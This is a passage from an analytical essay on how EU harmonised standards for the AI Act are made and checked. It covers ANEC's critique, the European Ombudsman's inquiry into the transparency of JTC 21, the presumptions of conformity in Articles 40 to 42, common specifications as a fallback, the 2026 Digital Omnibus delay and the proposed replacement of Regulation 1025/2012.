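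ANEC's influence on the standard is harder to establish. In their notice of the approval, CEN-CENELEC credit ANEC's experts with advocating "clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection and accountability", but they do not identify any clause that ANEC proposed or any change that followed from its comments. An outsider could compare the enquiry draft with the published standard, but would need the confidential working documents to find out who prompted each change. The acknowledgement is therefore good evidence that ANEC had access, but only weak evidence that it participated effectively.

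### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. In July, before the Commission had answered, the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission answered the request in August, saying it did not hold the documents.

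The complaint asked for rules like those that govern the Commission's own expert groups, including published affiliations and minutes, declarations of interest by consultants, and a better balance of societal interests. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. ANEC's critique starts from the same point. Anjinho also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the ESOs produce or how, which she found hard to reconcile with recent case law.

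In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the process in detail but rejected the expert-group rules. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude any company that provides AI systems. This is a fair objection to adopting all the rules, but not to publishing affiliations, since a company's expert could disclose an employer and stay on the committee. On the request to publish affiliations, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

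In its *Public.Resource.Org* judgment of March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the judgment's principles of openness and transparency should also apply to how the standards are made. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

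In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness. But she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to require the ESOs to be more open.

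The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. According to her office's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office's announcement two days later put that request in its headline, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

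The Ombudsman's decision weakens the charge that the Commission has neglected its duties. It is less relevant to ANEC's complaint, because the Ombudsman judges the conduct of EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Participation may also remain ineffective even if, as the Ombudsman found, the Commission is working to increase it. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so the minutes and affiliations may stay confidential.

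### ANEC's proposals on participation

ANEC and BEUC propose changing Regulation 1025/2012 so that national standards bodies let civil society groups take part free of charge. The bodies would also have to publicise enquiries and give free access to the drafts. As good practice, they would invite people who comment to the meeting on their comments. The Commission would advertise the drafts on its consultation website. These changes would be fairly cheap and would help at the stage when most outsiders first see a text.

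ANEC and BEUC propose public funding to address the shortage of time and staff. Each member state would choose and fund a consumer organisation to work with its national standards body, perhaps through a consumer council like the one at DIN in Germany. They also suggest that industry could contribute indirectly, for example through a common fund. At European level, the Commission would have to fund the Annex III organisations adequately, taking account of how much standardisation work it had planned for the year.

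Under the proposal, those organisations could do more than attend and comment. They could chair any technical body, appeal against a standard at any stage, and help the Commission and the ESOs assess whether a finished draft meets the Commission's request. They would also take part automatically when ISO or IEC drafts a standard for Europe. On particular subjects, the Commission could name further civil society groups in the standardisation request and give them direct, free access, provided they contributed actively. An equality organisation could then work on the bias standard without first persuading a national body to nominate it.

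The list of rights does not include a vote, so national bodies would still decide. ANEC's main power would be to delay a text or persuade the Commission not to accept it. That would be a considerable improvement on an opinion that the national bodies can ignore. These rights could also slow a process that has already missed its deadlines, particularly if four organisations could appeal at every stage.

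ANEC and BEUC also want to require public authorities to take part, which member states currently only have to encourage. Under the proposal, national authorities, especially those that check products on the market, would have to join the national work on harmonised standards, and Commission officials would attend the European meetings, as they already do for AI. The Commission says it has repeatedly urged national authorities to join JTC 21, but ANEC and BEUC note that competition for resources has led authorities to withdraw from standardisation over the past few decades. A legal duty would reverse this only if authorities also had the budget to take part.

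The Ada Lovelace Institute also supports more funding and would widen the categories of Annex III organisations, which now leave many affected interests unrepresented. But it doubts that broader participation would provide the legal and political guidance needed to interpret the Act's requirements. ANEC's own argument supports this doubt, since adding consumer experts may improve a committee's decisions without giving the committee the democratic mandate it lacks.

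Some of these ideas may now reach the legislature. By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, lists new requirements on transparency and inclusivity among the proposal's main elements. The European Parliament and the member states must still negotiate the text, while JTC 21 continues to work under the existing rules.

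## Limits on the presumption of conformity, and common specifications as a fallback

Besides wider participation, ANEC wants limits on the legal effect of a standards committee's work, and a fallback in case the committee produces nothing adequate.

### What the presumption does in a dispute

Suppose a market surveillance authority suspects that an AI company's credit-scoring system disadvantages one group of loan applicants, and the company shows that it followed a cited standard on bias. The burden then shifts to the authority to prove that the company departed from the standard, that the standard does not cover the disputed point, or that the system breaches Article 10 anyway.

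An authority would struggle to prove that a company that followed the standard had breached Article 10. Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of fairness, so the authority would have to argue that a method the Commission had accepted was inadequate. If the authority blames the standard, the Commission can review it and withdraw the reference, but companies can rely on the standard until the Commission does so.

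For biometric systems, standards also affect who checks compliance. Under Article 43, a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may assess its own system. Otherwise, an independent body must assess it. Providers of systems for the Act's other listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, assess their own systems whether or not they apply the standards or specifications.

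In other respects, the presumption is weaker than ANEC's critique might suggest. Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act. Under EU equality law, by contrast, if a rejected applicant sues the bank and establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to prove there was none.

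### The presumptions ANEC accepts and those it disputes

Article 40 contains the general presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. ANEC did not object to it in July 2021, and its later proposals would change how the Commission checks standards but would not remove their legal effect. ANEC's objections concerned Article 42, which creates two special presumptions that do not depend on a harmonised standard.

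Article 10(4) requires a provider's data to take account of the setting in which the system will be used, and Article 42(1) presumes that a system trained and tested on data from that setting meets this requirement. ANEC called Article 42(1) "an important loophole which should not be allowed". It doubted that any AI system was closed enough to have total control over the data it uses.

"Loophole" is too strong a word for Article 42(1). If an AI company trains a credit system on a bank's past loans in the region the bank serves, the data match the setting but may also reflect past discrimination by loan officers. Article 42(1) does not excuse the company from dealing with that bias, because the duties to examine data for bias are in Article 10(2). ANEC does have a point about oversight, because the Commission assesses a harmonised standard before the standard creates a presumption, but nobody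 outside the company has to approve its claim that the data match the setting.

Under Article 42(2), a system certified through an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that its certificate covers. ANEC questioned this presumption because the schemes might never exist and the EU's cybersecurity regulation has a different scope from the AI Act.

The legislators kept both special presumptions. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the Act as adopted in 2024.

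| Provision | Proposal of 2021 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 40 | Presumption for high-risk systems that follow a cited standard | Same, extended to general-purpose AI models; adds a call for balanced representation in standardisation |
| Article 41 | Common specifications where standards are missing or insufficient, or to address specific safety or rights concerns | Common specifications only after a standardisation request and a listed failure |
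| Article 42(1) | Data "concerning" the geographical, behavioural and functional setting | Data "reflecting" the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting |
| Article 42(2) | Presumption based on a cybersecurity certificate | Same in substance |

The new wording of Article 42(1) may even be looser, because "or" could mean that matching one aspect of the setting is enough.

### What ANEC draws from two judgments

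ANEC and BEUC also want to keep harmonised standards out of certain domains, including the interpretation of Charter rights, and to have a new board check the rest. They base much of this on two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice.

In the first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier of crushed stone, blaming the stone for cracks in a Dublin youth centre. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" by virtue of the presumption it creates. A national court that is unsure what a clause on bias testing means in a harmonised AI standard can therefore ask the Court of Justice. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was of adequate quality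 under ordinary sales law.

ANEC and BEUC conclude that the European Commission must scrutinise harmonised standards closely, and that Regulation 1025/2012 should give it final responsibility for their compliance with EU law and the Charter. The Commission accepts that the judgment requires it to monitor the work on these standards and assess the final drafts. It also moved references to the standards from the Official Journal's C series, which contains notices, to the L series, which contains legislation. The judgment supports ANEC's position on supervision, but it does not prohibit standards on any subject.

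*Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the judgment on disclosing harmonised standards, arose after the Commission refused to give two non-profit groups the text of standards for toys. Michael Veale of University College London said that the Commission now has to grant free access when someone requests documents, and that a full set of the standards a law refers to can cost hundreds of euros (Fortuna, *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding*, March 2024). CEN and CENELEC replied that the judgment leaves their copyright intact.

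ANEC and BEUC had asked for free access six weeks before the judgment. They argued that people must be able to consult the law, and that a consumer organisation with the text could find out whether a product follows the standard its maker relies on. The second argument is stronger for toys than for AI, because anyone can buy a toy and test it, but an outsider who reads a standard on data quality still needs the provider's data or documentation to know whether the provider followed it.

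ANEC has since softened this demand, asking for "controlled read-only access" in *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, its 2026 summary for the CEN-CENELEC newsletter. National standards bodies depend on income from selling standards, and read-only access would protect more of that income than free copies would.

Free access also comes too late for readers to influence a standard. Veale told Fortuna that the judgment does nothing about standards on fundamental rights being made "unaccountably and behind closed doors". ANEC's proposals on participation and scrutiny are meant to deal with that problem.

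### Who checks a finished standard

Until recently the Commission relied heavily on outside experts, known as HAS consultants, to check whether draft harmonised standards met the legal requirements. A Commission report quoted by ANEC and BEUC found that only 27.58% of the consultants' assessments between 2016 and 2020 were positive, mainly because the drafts were inadequate under EU law. ANEC and BEUC say this "questions the claims" that the system is delivering.

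The figure shows that drafts often had legal defects when the consultants assessed them. It does not show that about 72% of standards were unfit for use, because it counts assessments rather than standards, covers all sectors, and can include several assessments of the same draft as it was corrected. If every draft failed three times and then passed, only 25% of assessments would be positive, even though every standard eventually met the law. The low rate also suggests that the consultants were willing to reject drafts. ANEC and BEUC's stronger complaints are that a private consultancy hired the consultants, that most of them were technical experts, and that the Regulation did not define their role.

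The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it would assess the AI standards in-house. Its AI Office carries out the assessment with support from the JRC, and officials who observe JTC 21 can point out problems early. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

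The Commission said it would base the final review on the checklist written for the HAS consultants. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and it should avoid interpreting legal requirements. These criteria conflict when the standard deals with bias. A standard that told banks which measure of fairness to use would be clear enough but would probably interpret the law, and leaving the choice to banks would allow arbitrary choices. The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. That makes sense for toys but does not fit a standard on quality management, which governs how a company works.

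As an alternative, ANEC and BEUC proposed a Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission. Its members would have included experts in fundamental rights, accessibility, sociology and consumer affairs as well as engineers. The board could have rejected a standard because one company had too much influence on the drafting. It would also have considered appeals by the Annex III organisations and published its reasons. In July 2025, ANEC replied to a Commission call for evidence on revising Regulation 1025/2012. It no longer used the board's name but still wanted a permanent, independent and transparent body with the same range of expertise (ANEC, 2025).

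In-house assessment partly meets this demand, because officials are more accountable than consultants hired by a private firm. But the Commission described its staff's expertise as technical knowledge of AI and experience of standardisation, and did not mention fundamental rights. A board could supply expertise in fundamental rights, but it would face the same difficulty as the checklist, because its members would need their own view of what non-discrimination requires to tell whether a standard had interpreted it. Its independence would also be in question if it sat inside an institution that urgently wanted the standards finished.

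### When the Commission can write the rules itself

Common specifications have the same legal effect as a cited harmonised standard. The Commission adopts them by implementing act, so representatives of the member states vote on its draft. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

ANEC supported this fallback in July 2021 because the ESOs can refuse a standardisation request. It did so on the condition that the Commission consult stakeholders extensively on the draft, "beyond the usual comitology procedures", in which member-state representatives vote.

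The 2021 proposal gave the Commission wide discretion. It could act whenever it considered standards insufficient or saw a specific concern about safety or fundamental rights. Article 41 as adopted requires it to have requested a standard first, and then one of these failures:

- no ESO accepted the request
- the ESOs missed the deadline
- the standards insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns
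- the standards do not comply with the request

The Commission must also not have cited a harmonised standard covering the requirements in question, and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. This limits the usefulness of the ground on fundamental rights. If a cited standard on bias turns out to protect people badly, the Commission would have to withdraw the reference to it before adopting a common specification in its place.

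The final text partly meets ANEC's condition. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry, civil society and academia. The Fundamental Rights Agency, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are among its permanent members. But Article 41 does not require the broad consultation ANEC requested.

In February 2026, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to develop common specifications for the AI Act. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay in the standards, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. CEN and CENELEC had already missed the August 2025 deadline, which is one of the failures listed in Article 41. The Commission could still wait, because Article 41 provides that it "may" act and does not define a reasonable period.

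The main argument against common specifications is that the Commission would need outside expertise to write them. It values the standardisation process because it reflects the state of the art and a consensus among industry and societal groups. About a dozen officials were enough to review the drafts in 2025, but writing requirements and tests for every type of high-risk system would take many more people. The Commission would probably have to ask for help from the same specialists who draft the standards. Companies that sell worldwide would also face a European text with no international equivalent.

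Common specifications would, however, fix several of the defects ANEC alleges. Anyone could read them for free in the Official Journal. National governments would vote on them, and the European Parliament could object that the Commission had exceeded its powers, though it could not veto them. A public official would also be responsible for the result.

Common specifications would not settle who decides what a right requires. In the loan example, officials would have more authority than a standards committee to choose between equal approval rates and accurate prediction, but they would still be interpreting non-discrimination without a decision by the legislature. ANEC seems to recognise this, since it said in July 2025 that common specifications must also meet requirements of democratic legitimacy, legal scrutiny and public interest representation. The fallback is also temporary, because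 once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the common specification, and the committee's text replaces it.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

By autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline, and the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than a year. Industry groups, including the German digital association Bitkom, sought a delay. The main argument for delaying the rules is that companies would otherwise have to design systems and pay for assessments without knowing what authorities would accept, and might have to redo the work when the standards arrived.

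ANEC (2025) opposed any postponement in its reply to the Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus. It argued that harmonised standards are voluntary and therefore "not a precondition for legal obligations", that the risks to consumers already exist, and that companies are used to working under rules while standards develop. It attributed the delay in the standards to technical complexity, inefficient management, and a lack of understanding and "obfuscation" about what they should contain.

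ANEC is right that the duties in Articles 9 to 15 bind providers whether or not a standard exists, and the General Data Protection Regulation shows that companies can work under broad duties without a presumption of conformity. But ANEC's 2025 claim that the Act contained clear obligations that providers "can already act upon" fits awkwardly with the rest of its critique. In January 2024, ANEC and BEUC had said that many of the Act's requirements were "vaguely drafted". Both statements can be true of different articles. A provider can start logging events or documenting its system without a standard, but it cannot be sure which disparities between groups an authority will tolerate.

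If the rules had applied on time, without standards, providers would also have had to defend their choices to authorities, and some disputes would have reached the courts. Authorities and courts, rather than standards committees, would then have been the first to decide what a right requires. ANEC's critique implies that they are better placed to do so. But companies would have faced uncertainty, probably especially small ones with little legal help.

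The European Union adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. It delayed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed that the rules start once standards or other support were available, and no later than the new dates. The fixed dates preserve part of ANEC's principle, because the rules will apply even if the standards are unfinished.

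The Omnibus did not end reliance on harmonised standards: the Commission cited EN 18286 more than two months after the amendments took effect.

### The reform of Regulation 1025/2012

ANEC's demands for excluded domains and a new assessment body would require changing the general law on standardisation. From 24 September to 17 December 2025, the Commission consulted on revising that law, according to the European Parliament (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the revision as one of three reviews grouped under the name European Product Act, alongside those of the NLF and market surveillance. CEN and CENELEC say in *European Product Act* that they prefer a package of two legal acts.

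ANEC took part at each stage. In July 2025 it asked for amendments to Regulation 1025/2012 rather than a full revision. In January 2026 it proposed an "NLF check", which would require the Commission to show that the product-safety method suits a subject before proposing a law based on it (ANEC, 2026). It also repeated its call for precise essential requirements. An NLF check might have led the Commission to choose another model for the AI Act or to write more detail into it, but it would not affect a law already in force.

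The Commission presented its proposed replacement for Regulation 1025/2012 on 6 October 2026. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would create repositories giving free access to standards developed under EU law and clarify that common specifications are "a targeted fallback measure". The proposed access goes further than the read-only system ANEC now asks for.

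Other parts of the proposal aim at speed, which ANEC distrusts. The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. ANEC's July 2025 reply pointed out that the average of 6.1 years ran from the Commission's request to citation, and that drafting took only 3.2 of those years. If the other 2.9 years stayed the same, drafting would have to shrink to about 1.1 years to meet the target. Consumer groups, which have few experts, would find that pace difficult. The Commission can avoid most of this pressure by spending less time on its own tasks, such as preparing requests and assessing finished texts.

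The proposal would also allow interim documents to support conformity before a full standard is ready. In its factsheet on the revision, ANEC accepts alternatives to full standards only as a last resort and with full stakeholder involvement. An interim document on bias could give companies early guidance, but if it also carried a presumption of conformity, its choices would have legal effect before most outsiders had a chance to comment.

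According to Adach, the proposal includes a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. Neither would replace the board that ANEC and BEUC wanted unless it assessed finished standards and had experts in fundamental rights. Lobbying on the proposal continues. On 3 December 2026, Small Business Standards and two business associations published the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which calls for stronger representation of small firms.
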